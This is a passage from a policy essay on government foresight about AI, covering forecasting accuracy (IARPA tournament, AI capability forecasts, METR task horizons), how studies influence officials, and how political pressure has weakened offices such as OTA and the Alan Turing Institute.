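On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He wanted them to reach a common view of the new dangers and to have trustworthy outside tests of the strongest models (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

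The UN panel could help governments reach a common view of the dangers, and its May 2027 report would arrive six months before the deadline. Governments will discuss the report at a meeting in New York, where the co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The panel cannot test AI models itself, because its mandate is to summarise other people's research and it has no laboratory and no right to examine a company's models. Governments would have to assign testing to national bodies such as AISI or create a new one.

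Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will inherit the deadline, and will also have to find money for the panel.

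## How accurate has such analysis been, and has anyone acted on it?

The accuracy of an analysis does not determine whether it influences policy. British ministers quoted the £400 billion estimate of AI's benefits for most of 2025, although their own department later estimated them at less than a third of that. Accuracy is easier to measure than influence, at least when a forecast is precise enough to check.

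### The IARPA tournament

Early evidence on expert forecasting was discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on subjects such as wars and emerging economies. He reported in 2005 that the specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. But he had promised them anonymity, so their reputations were not at stake and they had less reason to try hard.

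IARPA, the intelligence research agency, wanted to know how accurate forecasters could become. From 2011 to 2015 it paid five university teams to compete at estimating the probabilities of world events, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Intelligence officials chose the questions, on topics such as the price of oil and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Each team could decide how to recruit and train forecasters and combine their forecasts.

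IARPA compared the teams by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores:

If it happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25 every time. Exaggerated confidence worsens the average score. If events of a certain kind happen 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.21, while one who says 90 per cent to sound more decisive will average 0.25, the same as always answering 50 per cent.

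Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team's best method beat the simple average of forecasts by untrained volunteers working alone by 60 per cent, and the other teams by 40 per cent. The team had assigned volunteers at random to different working conditions, so it could tell what helped. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, as did putting them in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added 35 per cent.

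The team also grouped together its top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. They were just as accurate the following year, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues were reporting their own win, but they had not chosen the questions, and the forecasts were scored against what actually happened.

A ministry could copy most of these methods cheaply. But the tournament is weak evidence about long-term analysis because its questions had to close within a few years. One question from September 2011 was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012, about eight months later.

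### Forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, tried a much longer horizon in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts for forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some as far ahead as 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants both for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament ran for four months and ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

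The organisers later checked the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that some of the biggest surprises were about AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
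| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecast of 2.3 per cent for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. But the participants were too optimistic about some technologies, such as green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 against a median superforecaster estimate of $4.50.

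Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

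The tournament also found that people who forecast the short-term questions well held similar views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 to people who forecast them badly. Governments therefore can't assume that advisers with good short-term records give more reliable long-term warnings or reassurances. The next questions close in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

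Later forecasts of AI's capabilities were also mostly too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so this evidence supports his earlier view, but he also scored his own forecasts and found that several were much too slow.

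Forecasts over a single year did better. The median respondent to a survey expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7 per cent. The research group Epoch AI shows in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the largest error was on a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI research speeding up until machines far surpassed people in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75 per cent. Governments that took the scenario seriously but added a year or two to its timeline would have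 been closer to the truth than those that dismissed it as science fiction.

These forecasts are mainly about technology, but a finance ministry needs forecasts about society. Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or total employment by late 2026, and Todd notes that they were right. This is weak evidence of skill, because forecasts of no large change in the near term are usually right. Political forecasts look less accurate. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed account of the next five years. Nardo (2026) reviews it in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and concludes that the technical predictions held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

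### *Global Trends* in hindsight

*Global Trends*, the American intelligence report that Gabbard ended in 2025, has the longest public record. Its editions described the world 15 to 20 years ahead, and the target dates of several have now arrived.

The best-known success of the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends reports is anticipating a pandemic. The 2008 edition, about the world in 2025, described a new and highly contagious respiratory disease spreading worldwide. It mentioned coronaviruses as a possible source and parts of China and Southeast Asia as likely starting points. The 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced international travel. Covid-19 arrived three years earlier. The analysts deserve some credit, but many scientists had given similar warnings since the SARS outbreak of 2003.

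The warning also can't be scored, because the 2008 edition said that a pandemic could happen by 2025 without giving a probability. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 per cent, so a forecaster who uses such words can claim success whatever happens. Scenario writers can fairly reply that they aren't trying to predict a single future, but a report with enough scenarios will usually contain something that comes true, so one correct scenario proves little.

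Before writing *Global Trends 2030*, its 2012 edition, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of the four earlier editions. The reviewers found that the analysts had usually got the direction of change right, including China's rise and Russia's decline, but had underestimated its speed. China's power had grown faster than predicted. They also thought the reports assumed too much continuity and said too little about crises. The 2004 edition, for instance, assumed American dominance would last until 2020, but the 2008 edition dropped that assumption. The council chose the reviewers and summarised their findings itself, although it published criticism it could have kept private.

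Forecasters correctly predicted the direction of change in China, and later in AI, but expected it to take longer than it did. A government can allow for this error by considering, for any plan, what would happen if the change took half as long as forecast.

### When the technology moves faster than the study

A long study of AI may be out of date before anyone reads it. METR measures AI by the length of software task it can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, the growth over the course of a study is:

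growth = 2^(months of work ÷ 3.6)

| Kind of study | Time taken | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First report of the UN panel | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| GAO study of AI and workers, as proposed in the House | Up to 1 year | 10 times |
| Gladstone's report for the State Department | 13 months | 12 times |
| Full OTA assessment | 18 months to 2 years | 32 to 100 times |

The table applies today's rate to all four studies, so it shows what would happen to a new study of the same length, not what happened to the original. The formula is also too unreliable to use as a forecast over long periods. It gives growth of about a million times over the six years of a climate panel's cycle.

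METR's measure has other limits. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though METR's scale treats the two advances as equal.

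*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

Tests with clear answers may also make AI look more capable than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, a ministry that plans for jobs to disappear at the speed of METR's curve will expect the losses too soon. But even if the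 doubling time were twice as long as METR's, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold over a two-year study.

Conclusions that depend on what the best model can currently do go out of date first. Gladstone's example of an 18-month limit on copying GPT-4 lasted about five months. A list of occupations that AI can't yet perform would probably not last much longer.

Findings about taxes, laws and institutions stay accurate longer because these change slowly. For example, the OBR's estimate of the revenue lost if wages' share of GDP halves would apply in either 2040 or 2075, as long as tax rates stayed the same. A new model doesn't change how long a parliament needs to pass a tax reform, or the fact that AISI has no legal power to demand access to models.

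Analysts can make the rest of a study last longer by writing its conclusions as conditions. For example, a report could recommend that hospitals strengthen their computer defences once downloadable models trail the best closed ones by less than six months. AISI can then update its estimate of the gap every quarter without anyone having to rewrite the report. The slow, careful work goes into choosing the threshold and the response, where outside review is most useful.

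### Faster forecasts from AI

AI could also speed up the forecasting. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer far more cheaply and quickly.

Several AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that mixes questions about economic and other data with questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that comparing them with newer AI required a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with human forecasts made at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the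 objection is reasonable. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Ministers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to employment if they taxed AI, compared with what would happen if they didn't. When the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander. AI systems can make forecasts much faster than people, but so far they have underestimated AI, as human forecasters have, and this is the error that matters most for this subject. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at only 5 per cent.

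### How studies reach officials

Researchers who study how officials use analysis usually ask them about it. For *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas showed 155 American mental health officials summaries of real research and asked how useful each study would be. The officials valued good methods and practical advice, and they also valued studies that challenged current policy. This is encouraging for anyone who writes long-range warnings, but the officials were only rating summaries for a researcher and risked nothing by favoring an inconvenient study.

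Weiss argued in other work that research seldom settles a particular decision. More often, its ideas spread slowly among officials and change how they see a problem. She called this process enlightenment. Long-term analysis may work mainly this way. A minister who has read five scenarios for 2030 might later ask a better question about a contract for AI software, without remembering where the question came from.

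David Whiteman's *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making* (1985) examined how congressional committees used some of the reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It distinguished three uses: staff sometimes used a report to form a position on a subject where they had none, sometimes to fill in the details of a position they already held, and sometimes to defend that position against opponents. A count of how often members cited OTA would mix all three together, and only the first clearly involves analysis changing someone's mind.

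In 2021 the School of International Futures, a British non-profit, compared eight countries' foresight systems in *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world*, a report for the UK Government Office for Science. The report found that foresight needs skilled analysts, steady demand from senior leaders and a route into ordinary policy work. It relied partly on information from people who do foresight work. It also looked mainly at governments with a reputation for foresight, so it can show what they have in common, but governments where foresight failed might have the same features.

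### A warning heeded and a warning ignored

In April 2004 a British government Foresight project published *Future Flooding*, which looked 30 to 100 years ahead. It combined four scenarios for society with different amounts of climate change, and estimated that if policy stayed the same, annual flood damage would rise from about £1 billion to between £1.5 billion and £21 billion by the 2080s.

The environment department, which was responsible for flood policy, had sponsored the project and within months drew on its results in a consultation on a new flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*. In July 2007 ministers announced that spending on flood protection in England would rise from £600 million a year to £800 million by 2010-11. The study probably influenced both decisions, because it gave its findings in pounds to a department that had a budget to set. But severe floods hit Hull and Sheffield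 in June 2007, days before the spending announcement, and ministers might have increased spending without the study.

In 1998 the Pentagon chartered a commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, to study national security up to 2025. In its first report, in September 1999, the commission warned of attacks on the United States and predicted that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". In early 2001 it proposed merging the border, customs, coastguard and emergency agencies into one department for homeland security.

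Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to do this in March 2001, but Congress had not passed it by the summer. In May President Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a separate review of the country's preparations. Terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, which took in many of the agencies the commission had listed.

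The commission was right about the danger, but the government did little about its warning before the attacks. Acting on it might not have prevented them, because the commissioners did not predict how or when terrorists would strike, and a new department could hardly have been working properly by September. Their plan had more influence after the attacks, when Congress needed a proposal quickly and could use one that already existed. Reports on AI that get no response at first could have a similar delayed effect.

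### Why influence is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what Britain would have spent on flood defences without *Future Flooding*. The invented example of job losses could give a study a value in pounds only because it included the cost of having no study. A real government makes each decision once, usually after hearing from many advisers, and there is rarely a similar government that didn't receive the report to compare it with. Alexander describes a plan by forecasting researchers to get around this problem by testing AI on a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

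A warning can also look wrong because a government acted on it successfully. If a ministry reads that AI will put a million clerks out of work, retrains them, and finds ten years later that most have jobs, the forecast will look like a false alarm, and critics can cite it as a reason to close the office that made it. An ignored warning that comes true is easier to recognise, so the famous cases, including the Hart–Rudman commission, probably make governments look more careless than they are. Forecasts can also look more accurate than they are, because people tend to forget the many warnings that governments rightly ignored.

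The people who know most about a study's influence often have a stake in how it is judged. Analysts want credit for good decisions, and ministers may prefer to say that the idea was their own or that evidence supported what they had already chosen. When advice is secret, as most of ONA's is, outsiders also can't check whether it came before the decision.

A government could get better evidence of whether a study changed its plans by having officials answer the same questions before and after reading it. They would record what they intended to do, how likely they thought the main risks were, and what finding would change their minds. This would take an afternoon. It would not prove that the new decision was better, and officials might understate their earlier certainty if they expected their answers to be published.

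## How do short-term political pressures affect such work?

Voters do little to reward politicians for funding long-term analysis or to punish them for cutting it. The best evidence for this comes from natural disasters, where researchers can compare government spending before and after a disaster.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared votes with federal disaster spending in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes. For each election, they added up both kinds of spending over the previous three years.

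The researchers controlled statistically for the fact that some counties always favour one party and some years are bad for any president. They found that the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more relief money than usual. Preparedness money made no measurable difference, even when the researchers left out each of the five elections in turn.

They also estimated the value of preparedness by comparing the damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in spending reduced damage by 0.11 to 0.13 per cent, depending on which other factors they allowed for. They concluded that an average dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

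The $15 figure is imprecise. If the return is proportional to the lower of those two estimates, the margin of error runs from about $4 to $26. The figure is also an average for past projects, so the next dollar might achieve less. But even $4 would be a good return, and the government was spending very little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election. Excluding grants to fire departments, most of which were a response to terrorism, the 2004 figure was 1 cent.

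Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters might behave this way. Relief is often paid to individuals, while a flood barrier's benefits are shared by a whole town. Television crews film rescues more readily than drainage works. Voters also can't see the damage that a barrier prevents, and the flood may come after the president who funded the barrier has left office.

Evidence from other countries supports part of this. When the Elbe flooded in August 2002, weeks before a German election, the government's response gained the main governing party about 7 percentage points in the flooded areas. Roughly a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election. Indian voters have punished governing parties for bad monsoons, though less severely where the government organised a vigorous relief effort.

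Voters who reward disaster relief but not preparedness aren't necessarily foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster can change how rational people vote because it lets them see how well their leaders perform. Preparedness gives them much less evidence. A voter who can't tell a useful flood study from a waste of money has some reason to ignore both. Whether or not voters are being rational, politicians still win votes through relief rather than preparedness.

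None of this research covered foresight offices, so applying it to them involves some guesswork, though the guess is fairly safe. In the American data, preparedness other than firefighting cost between 53 cents and $1.59 per person over three years, and voters did not respond to it. ONA cost at most about 18 cents per person over the same length of time, and much of its work was secret. Most voters are unlikely to notice whether such an office exists, so its future depends on the few people who deal with it.

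### When governments do invest

Some governments accept costs now for benefits much later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compares pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to explain when this happens. He argues that leaders must feel safe enough from electoral defeat to impose costs on voters, believe the policy will bring a long-term gain, and have the institutional power to get it past the groups that would pay for it.

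Canada's pension reform met all of these conditions. In 1995 the chief actuary warned that the national pension fund would run out by 2015. The governing Liberals faced a divided opposition, and the provinces, which had a say in any change, agreed to a plan. Contributions rose from just under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, and a new board invested the surplus.

Analysis mainly affects the second condition, leaders' belief in the gain. The Canadian actuary could show ministers when the money would run out, but he could not have made them feel safe electorally or persuaded the provinces to agree. A study showing that AI will shrink the income tax base by 2040 would have the same limits. A chancellor with a large majority and four years until the next election might use it to begin a reform, but one who expected to lose in six months probably wouldn't, even if she believed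 the study.

Jacobs's theory is about large policies that impose visible costs. A team of analysts costs voters almost nothing, so a minister doesn't need much courage to fund one. But the team does need protection from smaller pressures, which can build up without any public argument.

### How governments weaken an office

Governments can weaken long-term analysis by cutting its funding, tying its questions to this year's policy, withholding its findings, failing to retain its staff, or narrowing its remit.

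Short-term political pressures affect this work most visibly through budget cuts. An office funded annually needs majority support every year, so its opponents have to win only once to defund it. The people who benefit from its work are scattered and may not know that they benefit. A new majority in Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in this way to show that it was cutting Congress's own costs.

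Short-term political pressure is harder to see when immediate questions leave staff no time for long-term ones, because a study of AI in 2045 can go undone without anyone forbidding it.

The British government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise on how to govern AI and other uses of data, including where the law had gaps. The centre's early reviews dealt with how online platforms target people and with bias in automated decisions. The government had said it would give the centre a basis in statute but never did, and the centre came to spend more of its time helping organisations use AI responsibly. In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, the government disbanded the centre's board of outside advisers. In February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

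The new name fits the unit's new job, which is to help organisations adopt the technology well, on the assumption that they will adopt it. That work may have been more useful to a hospital than another review. But a unit with no outside board and no legal duty to advise the public is badly placed to raise a question its minister would rather avoid. AIEI could end up in the same position, given its agenda of "live policy questions".

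A government takes little political risk when it withholds a finding, because outsiders rarely know what they have missed. Gabbard's decision to scrap the draft of *Global Trends* became public only because she announced it. Analysts who have seen one report scrapped can also make the next one bland to keep it from being scrapped too, and leave no record of what they took out.

Staff may leave before a government has decided anything. A long study often depends on two or three people who know the data and have earned officials' trust, and they can usually find another job more easily than their colleagues. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who had long directed the Alan Turing Institute's programme to help public bodies use AI, left the institute in July 2025. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* describes the programme as successful. The article does not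 give their reasons for leaving, but the institute had been cutting jobs and projects for months.

Narrowing an office's remit attracts less attention than closing it, because the building, the name and most of the budget stay. AISI dropped bias from its focus, although it changed its name at the same time. The changes at the Turing Institute were larger and much less orderly.

### The Alan Turing Institute

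David Cameron's government founded the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 to study data science, and the institute added AI two years later. It is a charity with public, private and philanthropic funders, and more than a dozen universities back it. Foresight was never its main purpose, and most of its research was on health, the environment and national security. But it was one of the few large British institutions where researchers studied AI's effects on public services and everyday life, including how many children use AI and how romance scammers use it.

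The Alan Turing Institute was in difficulty well before ministers intervened. In April 2024 an independent panel found clear value in its work but thought its governance was holding it back as a national centre, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). The Conservative government had just given it a five-year grant of £100 million. At the end of that year, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would keep only 22 of its 104 projects.

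In July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, Doug Gurr, telling the institute to reform itself further and "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". He suggested appointing new leaders to match this purpose. He wrote that the institute should keep the money it needed to make the changes, but that further investment would depend on carrying out his vision, and that the government might review its long-term funding the following year. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* points out that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had recently accepted a NATO target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035.

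Kyle also wrote that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", as Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports. According to The Stack, he acknowledged the institute's independence but said it had to deliver value for money to citizens. As an independent charity, the institute could in principle have refused, but that would have been difficult because it had just received £100 million from the government.

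In August some of the staff sent an anonymous complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates English charities. They warned that Kyle's letter had caused "a crisis in governance" and that the institute could collapse if it lost the grant. Most of the complaint was about their own leaders, whom they accused of misusing public money, failing to deliver on the charity's mission and running the institute through fear. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that the commission later opened a compliance case. UnHerd (2025) was less sympathetic and attributed the complaint to people whose projects the institute was cutting. Even if that is true, their criticisms of the management may have been right.

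The leadership gave Kyle much of what he wanted. In its formal reply it agreed to do more on defence, but said it would continue important work on health and the environment where this supported the government's missions and the interests of the institute's private and philanthropic funders. The passage, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, suggests that having several funders gave the institute some room to bargain. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation on 4 September. Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle the same month, about two months after sending the letter.

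His policy continued after he left the post. In October a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would protect the institute's other research from its new work on cyber-defence. Baroness Lloyd replied for the department that defence was one of three "grand challenges", along with health and the environment, and welcomed the chair's promise to do more defence work. She gave no guarantee for other research (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025), and none of the three challenges is about the effects of AI on society or government.

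By then 78 projects had closed, finished or moved elsewhere. Girolami had announced a slightly larger reduction three months before the letter, so Kyle was not responsible for all of these changes. His main effect was probably on what replaced the projects. The institute chose protecting power, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks as its next mission, and asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how it could best support the government's plans.

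In April 2026 the research funder UKRI published the results of a midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute. The reviewers praised the institute's science but found its value for money and its fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, which would go further than making defence one of three challenges. UKRI gave the institute and its new chief executive until September to produce a plan for independent assessors to examine (*Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). On 30 November, Times Higher Education reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" (*Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'*, 2026). It is unclear how much of the institute's work on health, the environment or society will continue.

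Some kinds of strategic analysis may benefit from these changes. The institute already has a Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, and it has said it will do more to assess strategic threats. Defence planners may get better answers about how AI could change warfare by 2035, but health ministers have one fewer place to ask how AI will affect the training of doctors.

The episode is also an imperfect example of short-termism, because rearmament has a target ten years away. Kyle clearly changed what the institute studied, but it is less clear that he shortened the period it planned for. The damage to long-term work came mostly from uncertainty. In the 16 months after his letter, the institute changed its chief executive, lost senior researchers and rewrote its programme, and few people can plan a ten-year study in those conditions.

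### Does cost explain the closures?

Governments often say that they are saving money when they close or shrink an office. The table compares five cases.

| Body | Yearly cost | Years of life | Official reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | $21.3 million | 21 (1974 to 1995) | Duplicated other agencies | No funding since; GAO does some of the work |
| ONA | $10 million to $20 million | 52 (1973 to 2025) | To focus on pressing security challenges | Reopened after about seven months, with less money |
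| Strategic Futures Group | No figure published | Nearly 30, counted from the first *Global Trends* | Political bias and poor standards | No replacement |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Unclear | 5 (2018 to 2024) | New name to match its role | Became a team within DSIT |
| Alan Turing Institute | About £20 million from its main grant | 11, still open | Security needs and value for money | 78 projects closed, finished or moved |

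Cost explains very little of this. At its most expensive, ONA took about 0.002 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Gabbard's office gave no estimate of what closing the Strategic Futures Group would save. Kyle was willing to keep funding the Turing Institute if it changed its subject. Closing OTA comes closest to a real economy measure, but it saved each American about 8 cents a year.

Value for money is a more serious concern than cost, because a cheap office that produces nothing useful is still a waste. Grassley complained that ONA gave poor value, and reviewers made a milder version of the same criticism of the Turing Institute. This concern could explain why a government reformed either body, but it explains less well why Hegseth dissolved ONA before anyone had published a list of what it had produced.

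A better explanation for the closures is that, in each case, the people who controlled the money or the staff had new priorities, and the office had few allies powerful enough to object. Small budgets may even have made the closures easier. Closing a team of a dozen analysts draws some criticism, but much less political opposition than closing a shipyard and putting thousands of people out of work.

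A weakness of this explanation is that all five bodies are on the list because something went wrong. Some offices have probably annoyed ministers for years and kept their funding, and others may have closed for dull reasons that no journalist reported. Five cases can show that cost was not the main reason in most of them, but not how often an unwelcome finding puts an office in danger.

### The case for letting ministers decide

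Many of these decisions were also within a government's rights. Voters elect governments partly to change how public money is spent. Starmer's government had decided to spend more on defence, and a publicly funded research institute has no obvious right to be exempt from that change in priorities. If ministers could never redirect research, later governments would have to keep the priorities set in 2015.

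Some of the offices may have done weak work. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) describes a Centre for British Progress report calling for a complete overhaul of the institute's leadership and governance. According to UnHerd, researchers and former staff had complained that the institute failed to prepare the government for major technological developments. If they were right, the institute had failed at the task that supporters of long-term analysis care about most, and protecting its budget would have allowed that failure to continue.

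Making an analysis body impossible to close also makes it less accountable. Its analysts make political choices when they decide which dangers to study and whose losses to count, but voters can't remove them for choosing badly, as they could a minister. Because long-term forecasts take decades to check, a poor office could operate for an analyst's whole career before its errors became obvious.

These are good arguments for letting ministers choose subjects, set budgets and close offices that perform badly, but they don't justify withholding a finding because it is inconvenient. Voters need to know what the government's analysts concluded to judge whether a minister was right to ignore them, so a government that hides the conclusion weakens the accountability it appeals to.

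One way to tell whether a government cut an office's funding for legitimate reasons or because it disliked the office's conclusions is to ask whether the stated reason would still apply if the office had reached the opposite conclusion. Duplication, poor management and high costs would still apply, but a conflict with the president's priorities would not. A change of national priorities is harder to judge, because a minister can use it honestly to move money to an urgent problem or dishonestly to get rid of a critic.

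UKRI published its reviewers' criticisms of the Turing Institute, gave the institute several months to respond and arranged for outsiders to check the result. That was fairer than dissolving an office by memo in a day. But nine months before the reviewers recommended a focus on defence, a minister had demanded one in a letter and linked it to the institute's funding. It is hard to know what they would have recommended without that letter.

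## Which arrangements have lasted?

Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden each have a publicly funded body for long-term thinking that has lasted more than thirty years. Israel and Hungary set up similar offices by law, with more power over current decisions, but abolished them within ten years. Whether an office lasted seems to have depended less on a legal mandate than on how much trouble it could cause the government.

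### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish parliament created the Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession that had caught the country unprepared. The committee was temporary at first, and many members of parliament thought the ordinary committees could do the same work. In December 1999 parliament's constitutional law committee voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent, but the full parliament voted 96 to 73 to make it permanent (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020, *Encouraging a longer time horizon*).

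The committee has 17 members of parliament, from the parties in proportion to their size, with four clerks and a research budget of about €70,000 a year. The government must send parliament a report on the future once in each four-year term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Resolutions in the reply stay in force after an election until the committee withdraws them, and ministers report each year on what they have done in response. The committee doesn't handle bills or the budget, so it is largely free to choose its other subjects.

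The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future has a weak legal position, because parliament could abolish it by changing its own rules of procedure. But Koskimaa and Raunio found no desire to do so. The committee threatens no party or other committee, and few politicians would say in public that the future is unimportant. Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that it lasts partly because critics can regard it as a "harmless sideshow".

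From 2000 to 2018 the committee produced 76 publications, which few other members of parliament had time to read. Its reply to the government usually arrives at the very end of the term, when parliament is busiest. Most of its influence seems to come through its members' later careers. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had served on it. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, said it had significantly affected his later priorities. But ambitious politicians might have reached high office with the same ideas without serving on it.

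According to EPTA's *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022), an entry in a database of European technology assessments, the committee held written conversations with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, during a meeting and published them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Its 2025 study of humanoid robots, listed on the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, covers the period up to the 2040s, much further ahead than the British and OECD scenarios for 2030.

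### The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy

The Dutch government set up its Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) under a provisional decree in 1972, and parliament gave it a permanent legal basis in 1976. One of its first projects was a general survey of the country's future, which disappointed even the council's own staff, largely because of problems with forecasting methods. The WRR then turned to studies of particular issues.

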